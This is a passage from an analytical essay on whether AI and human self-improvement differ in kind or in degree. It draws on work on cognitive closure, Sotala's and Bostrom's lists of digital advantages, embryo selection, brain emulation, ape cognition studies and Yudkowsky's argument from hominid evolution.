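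None of this would surprise Deutsch, who told Patel that people understand universality only when they separate limits on time and memory from limits on what a machine can compute. For example, a universal computer could in principle simulate the whole universe, but no computer inside the universe would have enough time or memory to do it. The separation makes sense in a theory of computation, but it sets aside the limits that determine what a system can do in practice.

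### Who understands the answer

Even if the person lived long enough to finish all $10^{18}$ steps and got the right answer, she might not know what it meant. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers notes written in Chinese by following a rule book. Some philosophers reply that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man could not tell a friend what the conversation was about. So being able to run any program by hand doesn't show that people could understand its results.

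*The end of science* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Representational access is having an accurate theory of something, and imaginative understanding is grasping that theory intuitively. One of the paper's examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Moving a cube by the length of one edge in a new direction, at right angles to all its edges, traces out a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners where it starts and 8 where it stops, so the tesseract has 16 corners. The cube's 12 edges also count twice, and each of its 8 corners traces out a new edge as it moves, so the tesseract has 32 edges. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but hardly anyone can picture the shape.

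Physicists face a similar problem with quantum mechanics, which predicts experimental results extremely accurately but is notoriously hard to understand. Boudry and colleagues point out that physicists' intuition improves: beginners have to trust the mathematics, while experts can often tell that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. This suggests that people can slowly learn even very alien ideas, though the physicists needed decades of work on a theory that other people had invented and written down for human readers.

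Boudry and colleagues also argue that understanding can be spread across many people. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community as a whole does, because each part has somebody who understands it. If a machine did the work, there might be parts that nobody understood, and hiring more people would not necessarily fix that. Boudry and colleagues accept that science could eventually produce accurate theories that nobody can understand.

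### Cognitive closure and blind spots

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some truths are permanently out of reach. In 1989 he defined a mind as cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to understanding that theory. He thinks people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He says we understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which those elements combine, much as words combine into sentences. He thinks consciousness cannot be built up from parts of the brain in that way.

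Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued more generally that every mind has some built-in structure that limits which thoughts it can have, so there must be thoughts that we are not equipped to think. If Fodor is right, the same applies to every AI. People and AI systems could each be unable to understand some things that the other understands, which would be a difference in kind without either being superior.

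Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, replies that a limit on how a mind represents things does not necessarily limit which things it can represent. He imagines two creatures that need to specify a point in space. One gives coordinates. The other divides space into a grid, divides one square into a finer grid, and continues until it is precise enough. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can specify the same point.

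Vlerick also objects that McGinn and Fodor judge the mind without its tools, which he compares to judging what a crane can lift by the strength of its operator. McGinn could answer that more processing power won't help if people lack the right kind of thought. Vlerick replies that tools change how people reason as well as how much they can process. Kant argued that people could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to replace that picture. Vlerick concludes that closure is possible but that nobody has shown it follows from the structure of the brain.

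Boudry and colleagues put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of tools and colleagues could ever help, including tools that nobody has invented yet. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that human brains, which evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though the brain has changed little since then.

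Tools mostly help people who know what they are missing. In one of Vlerick's examples, a colour-blind man learns which things are red because his wife points them out. Without her, he might not know there was anything to learn. People with a gap in their thinking that nobody had noticed would not know which tool to build. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), a discussion of the limits of physics, similarly notes that nobody can carry out an experiment that nobody can think of. A computer doesn't need to notice its own gaps, because someone else can load a new program into it, whereas people have to come up with explanations themselves or get them from another mind.

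Sometimes people find a gap by accident. Ultraviolet light is invisible to us and was unknown until 1801, when Johann Ritter noticed that a silver salt darkened just beyond the violet end of a spectrum. Colleagues also help, because one person often notices what another has missed. But all human brains have much the same design, so colleagues would share any gap that came from it. The history of science is also a biased sample, because it includes only the gaps that people eventually found. A long run of successes is therefore weaker evidence against permanent gaps than Boudry and colleagues suggest. McGinn, on the other side, would have to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that we will never understand it.

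Like the colour-blind man's wife, an AI could notice something that people had always missed. They would then no longer need to find the gap themselves, and the only doubt would be whether they could be taught what the AI had noticed. Researchers can study this by trying to teach people concepts that machines have found.

Boudry and colleagues expect that any limit to science would be more like a swamp than a wall, with each advance taking more effort than the last but no point at which progress has to stop. This supports the view that AI and human self-improvement differ only in degree in principle. In practice, though, people might never catch up with an AI that had the resources to go much further than they could.

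### A dog that thinks very fast

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "weak superhumanity" for what Bostrom later called speed superintelligence. He thought strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say what. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

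Vinge uses the dog to lead readers to expect minds that differ from ours by more than speed, but Walsh adapts the example to argue against an intelligence explosion. Computers are much faster than neurons, but a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, so in his view faster hardware does not by itself bring more intelligence.

Yampolskiy answers that nobody has done the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. He also mentions people who have nearly normal abilities despite missing most of their brain tissue, which suggests to him that brain structures are quite general. He makes another comparison with the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster.

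The comparison with the processor assumes what Yampolskiy needs to show. A 286 is already a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but a programmer would have to write the speech-recognition software for it, and speeding up the processor wouldn't change that. As an example of what a dog might lack, Deutsch told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse in order to get free. A dog that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still lack that concept.

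The dog example illustrates how a mind could have limits that more thinking time can't overcome, but it isn't evidence that people have such limits. If we are universal explainers, then a person, unlike the dog, could reach any idea that another mind could reach, given enough thinking time. If we are not, some ideas might be as far beyond us as the trick with the bush is beyond the dog, and a million years of extra thinking would not help.

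The example is also a poor argument against fast progress by machines, because they need not start with a dog's abilities. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes this point with brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a human brain and could run it faster than the original. It adds that an AI might develop better mental representations and so think better as well as faster.

### Could a mind rewire itself?

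Vinge added that things might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. In recursive self-improvement, the mind would have to do the rewiring itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a short proof that no program can deliberately rewrite itself to solve a problem it could not already solve. Suppose one did. The rewriting would be part of its solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption that it could not.

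The proof does not distinguish what a system can do now from what it could do after changing. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can learn anything. A student who cannot solve an equation in September but can in December, after taking a course, was able to solve it in September only in the sense that she was able to learn how. Deutsch's claim about what people "could" understand is similarly ambiguous, because it includes what they could understand after adding any amount of software and hardware.

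Yampolskiy also reports a result by Mahoney that is harder to dismiss. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it measures complexity by the length of the shortest description. Suppose a program keeps rewriting itself without outside input. Its millionth version can be described by the original program and the number one million, because running the original for that many rounds produces it. Writing a number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so a million rounds of self-improvement add only about 20 bits to the description.

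This limits how much information the program can gain, but not how good it can become. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. A program that had worked out all those moves would play perfectly, yet its description would hardly need to be longer than the rules. People shut in a room where they couldn't do experiments would face the same limit, and both they and the program could escape it by taking in data from the world. The result therefore gives no reason to think that people and AI differ in kind.

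Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy also cites, rules out a general test for whether an arbitrary program has some interesting property, such as being intelligent. An AI that tried out programs at random would therefore have trouble recognising a better version of itself. As Yampolskiy notes, engineers who build a program for a purpose can partly avoid this problem because they don't have to test arbitrary programs. The theorem doesn't give an AI doing this engineering an advantage over a human either.

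### Hard problems and deadlines

Theorems about what is computable set the same limit for people and AI systems, but they allow any rate of growth below it. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem needs, is closer to practical concerns. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and accepts that nobody could solve some versions of it in the age of the universe. Thirty cities allow about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$ possible trips. A machine that checked $10^{18}$ trips a second would take about 140,000 years to check them all.

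A better method finds the best routes through small groups of cities and reuses them to build longer ones. For $n$ cities, it takes roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps, which for 30 cities is about $10^{12}$. The same machine would finish in about a millionth of a second. A student can learn the method in an afternoon, but carrying it out by hand for 30 cities, at one step a second, would take her about 30,000 years. She can therefore understand the method and still be unable to use it on a problem of this size without access to the machine.

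Speed alone gains little on a problem like this. With the better method, a person working by hand for a year could solve it for 16 cities, and a machine a billion billion times faster could solve it for 72 in the same time. Programmers have found cleverer methods that solve much larger cases, and shortcuts that usually give good answers, but Walsh argues that even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate answers to some problems. An AI that is enormously faster than people could get only a little further than they do on some problems, but could finish others, such as the calculation with $10^{18}$ steps, that people could not finish at all.

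Some problems also have a deadline. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* points out that people may need to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that let them solve problems, so if they don't solve it in time, they may never be able to. If a new disease were going to kill most people within a year, a cure that would take human researchers fifty years to find would be out of reach, even though nothing in the theory of computation rules out their finding it.

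## Ways of improving open to digital systems and to people

Under a deadline or budget, what a mind can achieve depends on how quickly it can improve and which parts of itself it can change. An AI system is software, so engineers can copy it, move it to another machine or rewrite it, but nobody can do these things to a brain. This engineering comparison is relevant to the self-application test and to reach in practice. It doesn't show how much a system would gain from a feature, because having access to a design is different from knowing how to improve it.

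### The list of digital advantages

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed the advantages that AI systems and uploads, which are hypothetical copies of human minds in software, might have over people. Some come from faster hardware, and others from self-modification or cooperation between copies. Digital minds might also avoid some human biases. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints them. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list six, all of which grow as computers become more powerful.

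The table lists those six next to their nearest human counterparts. It also includes direct editing, which Bostrom lists and which Genewein and colleagues discuss separately.

| Digital advantage | Nearest human counterpart | Do people have less of it, or none? | Could people acquire it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading, speaking, typing | Less | Perhaps a little, with brain implants |
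| Processing speed | Practice; more people on the job | Less | For work that divides, but faster single steps would need different hardware |
| Working memory | Four or five items in mind, plus paper | Less | On paper, but not in the head |
| Substrate independence (running on any suitable computer) | Writings that outlast their author | None | Only through brain emulation |
| Lossless copying | Having children and teaching them | None | Only through brain emulation |
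| Sharing of learning | Teaching | Less for what people can put into words; none for merging what two brains have learned | Not between brains |
| Direct editing of the design | Drugs, surgery, selective breeding | Almost none | Slowly through embryo selection, perhaps faster through emulation |

### Where people have less of the same thing

Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs about two billion cycles in that time. This ten-million-fold difference doesn't translate into an equal difference in thinking speed, because a large language model does many billions of operations for each word it writes and a brain has billions of neurons working at once. The difference matters more for work that has to happen in sequence, since a brain can't do much more than a hundred steps in a row in under a second.

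Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the speedup from $n$ workers when only a fraction $f$ of the work can run in parallel:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If 95% of a project can be divided among workers, a thousand workers finish it about 20 times as fast as one, and a million are hardly any faster. The same limit applies to a million copies of an AI. But faster hardware could also speed up the AI's work on the remaining 5%, and people can't speed up their own thinking that way. A mind that ran 10% faster than another would gain more than an extra month of work every year.

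People and digital systems differ greatly in how fast they take in and put out information, though the human figures are disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives Zheng and Meister's estimates that a person's senses take in about a billion bits a second and that everything the person does amounts to about 10 bits a second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the lower figure seems to hold for deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which in their view carries most of a person's information. A language model, by comparison, can take in several books in seconds. Genewein and colleagues report Neil Lawrence's argument that the narrow human channel is partly an advantage, because people can say so little that they have to form deep models of the world and of one another, while a machine that never had to compress its thoughts might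 not learn to.

None of this is by itself a difference in kind. People can extend their working memory by writing on paper, for instance, although Bostrom suspects that a mind with more working memory could grasp intuitively what people manage only by "plodding calculation".

### Copying a mind and merging what it learns

People have no real counterpart to copying a digital model. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton distinguishes mortal from immortal computation. A digital model's weights work on any suitable computer, so the model survives the destruction of the machine it runs on. What a person has learned depends on the quirks of that person's brain and dies with it. A younger person can acquire the knowledge only by learning to imitate what the older one says and does, a process Hinton calls slow and painful.

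Identical models can also pool what they learn. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model, which then train on different documents. Training raises the weight by 0.02 in the first copy and by 0.04 in the second. If both copies adopt the average change, the weight becomes 0.53 in each, and each copy has learned something from the other's documents. Companies do much the same for every weight, across thousands of processors, when they train a large model. The method works because a given weight has the same role in every copy. Two brains don't match connection by connection, so even a perfect record of one person's connections would be no use to another person's brain.

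The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* summarises a 2025 lecture in which Hinton said that this makes digital systems millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. A simple calculation gives an even larger ratio. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second can copy in 160 seconds.

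People mostly share knowledge by talking. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech carries about 39 bits a second in all 17 languages they studied. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains the calculation. Depending on the language, each syllable is worth between 5 bits (a choice among 32 possible syllables) and 8 bits (a choice among 256), and multiplying by the number of syllables a second gives nearly the same result everywhere. At that rate, sending the model's weights would take

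$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bits}}{39\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 13{,}000\ \text{years}$$

The figure of 39 bits a second describes the sounds of speech. Bergey and DeDeo, cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), estimate about 13 bits a second at the level of words. At that rate, the transfer would take about 39,000 years.

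These numbers are easy to misread because the size of a model's weights does not measure how much it knows. Engineers can often round each weight to four bits, which cuts the file by three quarters with very little loss of quality or knowledge. Speakers also leave out what their listeners already know. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a perspective on brain implants, that a few words can call up a large body of shared knowledge. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits in total. If that is right, a person speaking nonstop could recite all of it in about ten months.

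A link at 100 gigabits a second would send the same billion bits in a hundredth of a second, so the ratio between the two rates hasn't changed. But ten months is feasible for people, unlike 13,000 years, so the larger figure exaggerates how far teaching falls short. The listener would still forget most of the recital, and much of what people know, such as how to ride a bicycle, is never put into words.

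Copying also saves the time that human professions spend training each new member. Sotala notes that a child usually needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, whereas a copy of a digital mind needs only the hardware to run on. If a system took a year to train, its millionth copy would start work with everything the first had learned.

### Three routes to self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues describe three routes by which AI could improve itself, each with a parallel in human history. The genetic route changes the instructions for building a system, which are genes for people, and code and hardware designs for AI. The memetic route builds up knowledge that others can reuse, such as textbooks, proofs, software and the notes a model keeps. In the cooperative route, division of labour frees resources that support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein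 could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even with all the right textbooks.

Their example of the memetic route is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It searched ahead from each position to find better moves than its network first suggested, trained the network on the results, and then searched again with the better network. The weights changed constantly, but the architecture and learning procedure stayed as engineers had written them, so AlphaZero improved much as a pianist does by practising.

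People have depended on culture and cooperation because their genes change so slowly. AI systems have quick and detailed access to their own code. Genewein and colleagues suggest that design changes could therefore play a much larger part in AI self-improvement than they have in human self-improvement since *Homo sapiens* appeared. This seems plausible, and there is some evidence that software design can matter a great deal. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with about 1,000 of that due to better hardware and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

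That is a single, rather favourable example, and people wrote the algorithms. They can evidently take the genetic route with software whenever they like. But a planner who writes a better algorithm still has the same brain afterwards, whereas an AI that wrote a better algorithm for its own learning would have changed its core. In Sotala's simplest case, an AI reads a paper about a faster version of an algorithm it uses and switches to the faster version. Yampolskiy similarly says that researchers who use ever better software to build ever better AI are not improving themselves, because they "remain unenhanced". He also says that an AI would have to design a better kind of memory, not just buy more of the kind it already has, for the improvement to count as recursive.

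An AI might also add abilities that people are born without. Yudkowsky has proposed a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive computer code as directly as our visual system perceives objects, so that two programs that do the same job in different ways would look the same. Learning to read does something a little like this in people, since it leaves part of the visual cortex specialised for written words. But the brain has to adapt tissue that evolved for other purposes, while a software designer could build a module specifically for the task.

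Improvement through cooperation is the hardest to assess. According to Genewein and colleagues, groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation often consists only of different instructions to the same model. Bach (2010), whom Sotala cites, thinks that organisations such as companies and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to their power without changing its nature. Sotala replies that organisations can't speed up sequential thought or design new mental modules, and that they become less efficient as they grow, partly because members pursue their own interests. A group of identical programs with one goal might avoid such conflicts of interest. Bach's view accounts for differences of amount better than it accounts for the editing and copying of programs, since no organisation can edit or copy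 its members.

### Why access is not enough

Sotala points out that a mind has to understand its own architecture before it can tell which changes are sensible. He imagined that engineers would build an AI to be easy to understand, perhaps with its own design documents to read, and he expected uploads to have a harder time. Today's language models are more like his uploads. Engineers write the training code, which they and the models can read, but nobody writes the weights. A model might be able to inspect all trillion of its own weights without knowing what any of them did.

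A digital mind could improve itself by trial and error. It could make thousands of copies of itself, change each one differently, test them and delete the failures. People can't do this to themselves. Most experiments on self-modifying systems rely on something like it, but it works only as well as the tests, and the harm from some changes might not show up for a long time. The alternative is to require proof, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Genewein and colleagues note that the machine requires complete self-knowledge, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove.

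Copying also has a drawback, because copies share faults. If ten people check a proof independently and each has a 20% chance of missing an error, the chance that they all miss it is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If the checkers are instead ten copies of one model that tend to miss the same errors, the chance stays close to 20%. Random variation in the copies' answers, or different instructions, would help somewhat. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working together.

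Sharing weights has a related limit. Bostrom warns that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in a common format, so an AI that redesigned its architecture might no longer be able to merge what it has learned with what its predecessor learned. The new version could still learn from the old one's answers, but that is closer to human teaching than to copying a file.

People are still ahead in one important way. A person gets better at a job during her first month, while a language model's weights normally don't change. The business-software company Workday quotes Hinton as saying that present models lack "fast weights", connections that adapt and fade quickly, as synapses do. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring skills without losing old ones, among the unsolved problems. If researchers solve it, copies of a model could learn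 in a million workplaces at once and pool the results, which would make the sharing advantage far more important than it is now.

### Changing the human core

People have a few possible ways to change the brain's design or move the mind out of the brain. Embryo selection is the easiest to quantify. Parents in fertility treatment often have several embryos to choose from, and a laboratory can estimate a trait such as IQ for each by adding up many small genetic effects.

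Choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points on average if a test could read every relevant gene perfectly and genetic effects that simply add together accounted for half of the variance in IQ. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so those effects would have a standard deviation of $15 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 10.6$ points across the population. Roughly half of the genetic variance remains among children of the same parents, which reduces the figure to about 7.5 points, and the best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a genetic score that explained only 5% of the variance in IQ, the gain would be under four points.

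Each round of selection takes a human generation, some 25 to 30 years. Even with the perfect test and no loss of genetic variety, four rounds in a century would add at most about 46 points. The average child in such families would then score as highly as roughly one person in a thousand does today. The children of each round could do the research for the next, so people could pass the self-application test, though slowly. An AI system that took a year to produce its successor would go through a hundred generations in the same century. If biologists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, as they have with mice, they could fit several rounds of selection into the years before a child was born. Every child would still need to grow up and go to school.

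Brain–computer interfaces, which record or stimulate neurons through electrodes, work on a person who is already alive. Companies such as Neuralink hope that they will greatly increase how much information people can exchange with machines. Jiang doubts that the gains will keep pace with the number of electrodes. The estimate of about 10 bits a second counts only choices that affect the result of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts but the force of the keystroke doesn't. An implant could let someone type without moving her fingers, but she would still need to decide what to write next. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an advanced implant might be about as fast as talking on the phone.

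Jiang also argues that nobody could load a skill directly into a brain, because a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain would have to suit another person's hands, muscles and senses. Speed may also be limited. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold during evolution while their rhythms have stayed much the same, perhaps because the brain has to keep time with muscles. The argument is convincing for physical skills but weaker for abstract thought. Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of ideas and whether an implant could write in purely factual knowledge. Stimulation might well speed up learning, but it would still work through the brain's existing learning rules, which makes it closer to better practice than to a new design.

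Brain emulation would go much further, if engineers could scan a brain in enough detail. Sotala cites a 2008 estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that running one in real time would take between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ operations a second, and that a million dollars would buy that much computing power sometime between 2019 and 2044. The ten-million-fold range reflects how little anyone knew about the level of detail required. Scanning is probably a greater obstacle than computing power. In 2024, researchers published a wiring map of a whole adult fruit-fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion, and a wiring map leaves out much of what each connection does.

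If emulation worked, an emulated person could run on any suitable computer, make copies of herself and try out changes, such as adding neurons to one area of the cortex. She would move from the table's human column to its digital one, so the missing counterparts reflect a difference between brains and software more than one between people and AI. She would not get every advantage at once. Bostrom expects that first-generation emulations could not easily swap memories with one another, and Sotala expects that they might understand themselves too poorly to make many useful changes. She could still test a change to her brain in a copy first, and restore an earlier version if it went wrong.

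## Evidence from comparing humans with other apes

Nobody has redesigned a human brain, but evolution has changed one line of apes enough to make it far more capable than the others. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor from about six million years ago, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. The comparison is evidence about reach in practice and, because people have spent decades trying to teach apes, about teachability. It is only indirect evidence about self-application, because our ancestors did not design their own brains.

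### Darwin and "Darwin's mistake"

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the minds of humans and the higher animals differ greatly, but that the difference is "one of degree and not of kind". *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* quotes this sentence and objects that Darwin was judging animal minds by their similarity to ours, even though each species has evolved along its own path.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, make a different objection. They accept that the human brain evolved gradually, but argue that humans are the only living animals that can reason about relations between relations. Many animals learn relations they can perceive, such as whether two shapes match. Preschool children also understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues add that only people explain events by causes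 nobody can see, such as physical forces or another person's beliefs.

Some experiments seem to refute this. In these experiments, an animal that sees two identical shapes, AA, has to choose BB rather than CD. When it sees two different shapes, EF, it has to choose GH rather than JJ. Baboons and orangutans have passed versions of this test, but Penn and colleagues think an animal could pass by judging how much variety each display contains. Entropy, one measure of variety, is zero for a set of identical icons, one bit for two different icons and four bits for sixteen different icons.

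Fagot and colleagues taught the task to two baboons and two people using sets of sixteen icons, then cut the sample set to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they differed, as if they could hardly tell one bit of variety from none. Two baboons are a very small sample, but their errors are informative because an animal that understood "different" should not have failed only on those trials.

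Most of the published commentaries opposed the paper. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the gap looks sharp only because all our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. Wasserman (2008) points out in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, so animals given the same experiences might get further. *Crossing the Rubicon* contrasts the paper's conclusion with another from around the same time, that chimpanzees understand what others see, know and want to achieve, but not what they believe.

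The point about extinction is correct but doesn't settle much, since small steps can add up to a difference in kind. Part of the dispute is verbal. Penn and colleagues describe a difference in the *degree* to which humans and animals resemble a physical symbol system, meaning one that combines symbols by rules, as a computer program does. In their response to the commentaries, they conclude that their hypothesis has more in common with Darwin's views than with those of many present-day researchers. *why are we so odd?!* (Penn, 2011) quotes a passage in which Darwin called the difference "enormous". It is still disputed whether any upbringing could teach an ape to reason in the way Penn and colleagues describe, and Wasserman's proposal would be a way to test this.

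### The same tests for apes and children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether people simply have more general intelligence than apes or, as they hypothesised, are specialised for learning from one another. If people simply had more general intelligence, young children should beat apes at every kind of task. The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in sanctuaries, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and judging which of two quantities was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

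| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (understanding what others see and intend) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

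These results fit the specialised hypothesis much better than the general one, though the averages hide differences between tasks. Chimpanzees succeeded in using a stick to reach a reward 74% of the time, compared with 23% for the children. The children were better at working out from a noise where a reward was hidden, and at two other causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concede that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds, which would be close to what Penn and colleagues propose.

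The social average also depends heavily on the social-learning task, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the average. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. Using human experimenters might also have favoured the children, although Herrmann and colleagues say earlier studies found no sign that this matters on these tasks.

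The ages are a more serious problem for comparing the brain with culture. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had years of brain development ahead of them. Equal scores at those ages don't show that adult humans who had never been taught anything would match chimpanzees on physical problems. Social skill is also not enough to produce a civilisation. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees at social tasks and worse at physical ones, and dogs have no technology.

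### A larger primate brain

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg and a chimpanzee's about 400 g. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that people have about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of that size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) puts the human total at 86 billion. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large.

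*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. But the total number of neurons can't fully explain human abilities. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. People have more neurons than elephants in the cerebral cortex, which handles most deliberate thought.

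These counts suggest that a larger version of an existing design can do things that smaller versions never do. But they don't show that the design stayed the same, since two computers with the same number of transistors can run very different programs. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* describes evidence that human cortical neurons branch more than those of macaques, which may affect how they process information.

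### The cultural ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, explains the gap in a way that depends much less on what a single brain can do. In what he calls the ratchet effect, people copy techniques faithfully enough that each generation can start where the last one stopped, so improvements accumulate. Chimpanzees also have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these seldom build on one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich adds that large, well-connected populations accumulate more improvements because they have more inventors and more experts to copy. He points to European explorers who had the same kind of brain as the Inuit but died in Arctic regions where Inuit families had lived for generations, because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to survive there.

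A simple model shows why faithful copying matters so much. Suppose that each generation passes on a fraction $r$ of its techniques, adds improvements equal to 2% of what it inherited, and invents one technique from scratch. The number of techniques $S$ then changes from one generation to the next as follows:

$$S_{t+1} = (r + 0.02)\,S_t + 1$$

If people pass on 93% of their techniques, the total levels off at 20. At 97%, it levels off at 100. At 99%, it never levels off, and eventually grows by about 1% a generation. A small improvement in copying is enough to make the total grow indefinitely, even though the inventors are no cleverer.

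Those who stress culture conclude that accumulated external resources explain most of the difference between humans and other apes. The model is compatible with that, but something still has to raise $r$ from 93% to 99%. If a change in the brain did, a modest change to the core had an enormous effect by making external resources accumulate.

### Yudkowsky's argument from hominid evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the same history to argue that improving a mind's design can bring very large returns. Evolution took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to get to us. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, the later steps should have taken far longer. The brain also had to grow only about fourfold, not a hundredfold.

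Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy, and extra thinking is worth little, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses, perhaps the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so he infers that better designs made additional brain tissue more valuable.

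Evolution produced these differences slowly and without foresight. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by a fraction $s$ has only about a $2s$ chance of spreading through a population of $N$, and when it does spread, it takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of half a million, the chance is about 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. Engineers can foresee problems and change many parts of a design at once, so Yudkowsky expects them to find improvements more easily than evolution did. An AI that improved itself would also get better at making improvements, which our ancestors could not do because natural selection, rather than the ancestors themselves, was improving their brains.

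The argument from timing is weak because nobody has a scale for comparing the step to *Homo erectus* with the step to modern humans. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and also that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which could hide falling returns. He notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so the pressure for larger brains seems to have weakened recently.

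The energy argument also has a rival explanation. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors may have escaped the energy limits that keep other apes' brains small. Brains could then have grown because they became easier to supply with energy, even if extra thinking was no more useful than before. If cooking lifted those limits, as some researchers think, then an external resource helped to change the core. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* similarly describes mutually reinforcing cycles, some within an individual and others across generations. This makes the human case look more like recursive self-improvement than it does in Yudkowsky's account, though nobody was directing it.

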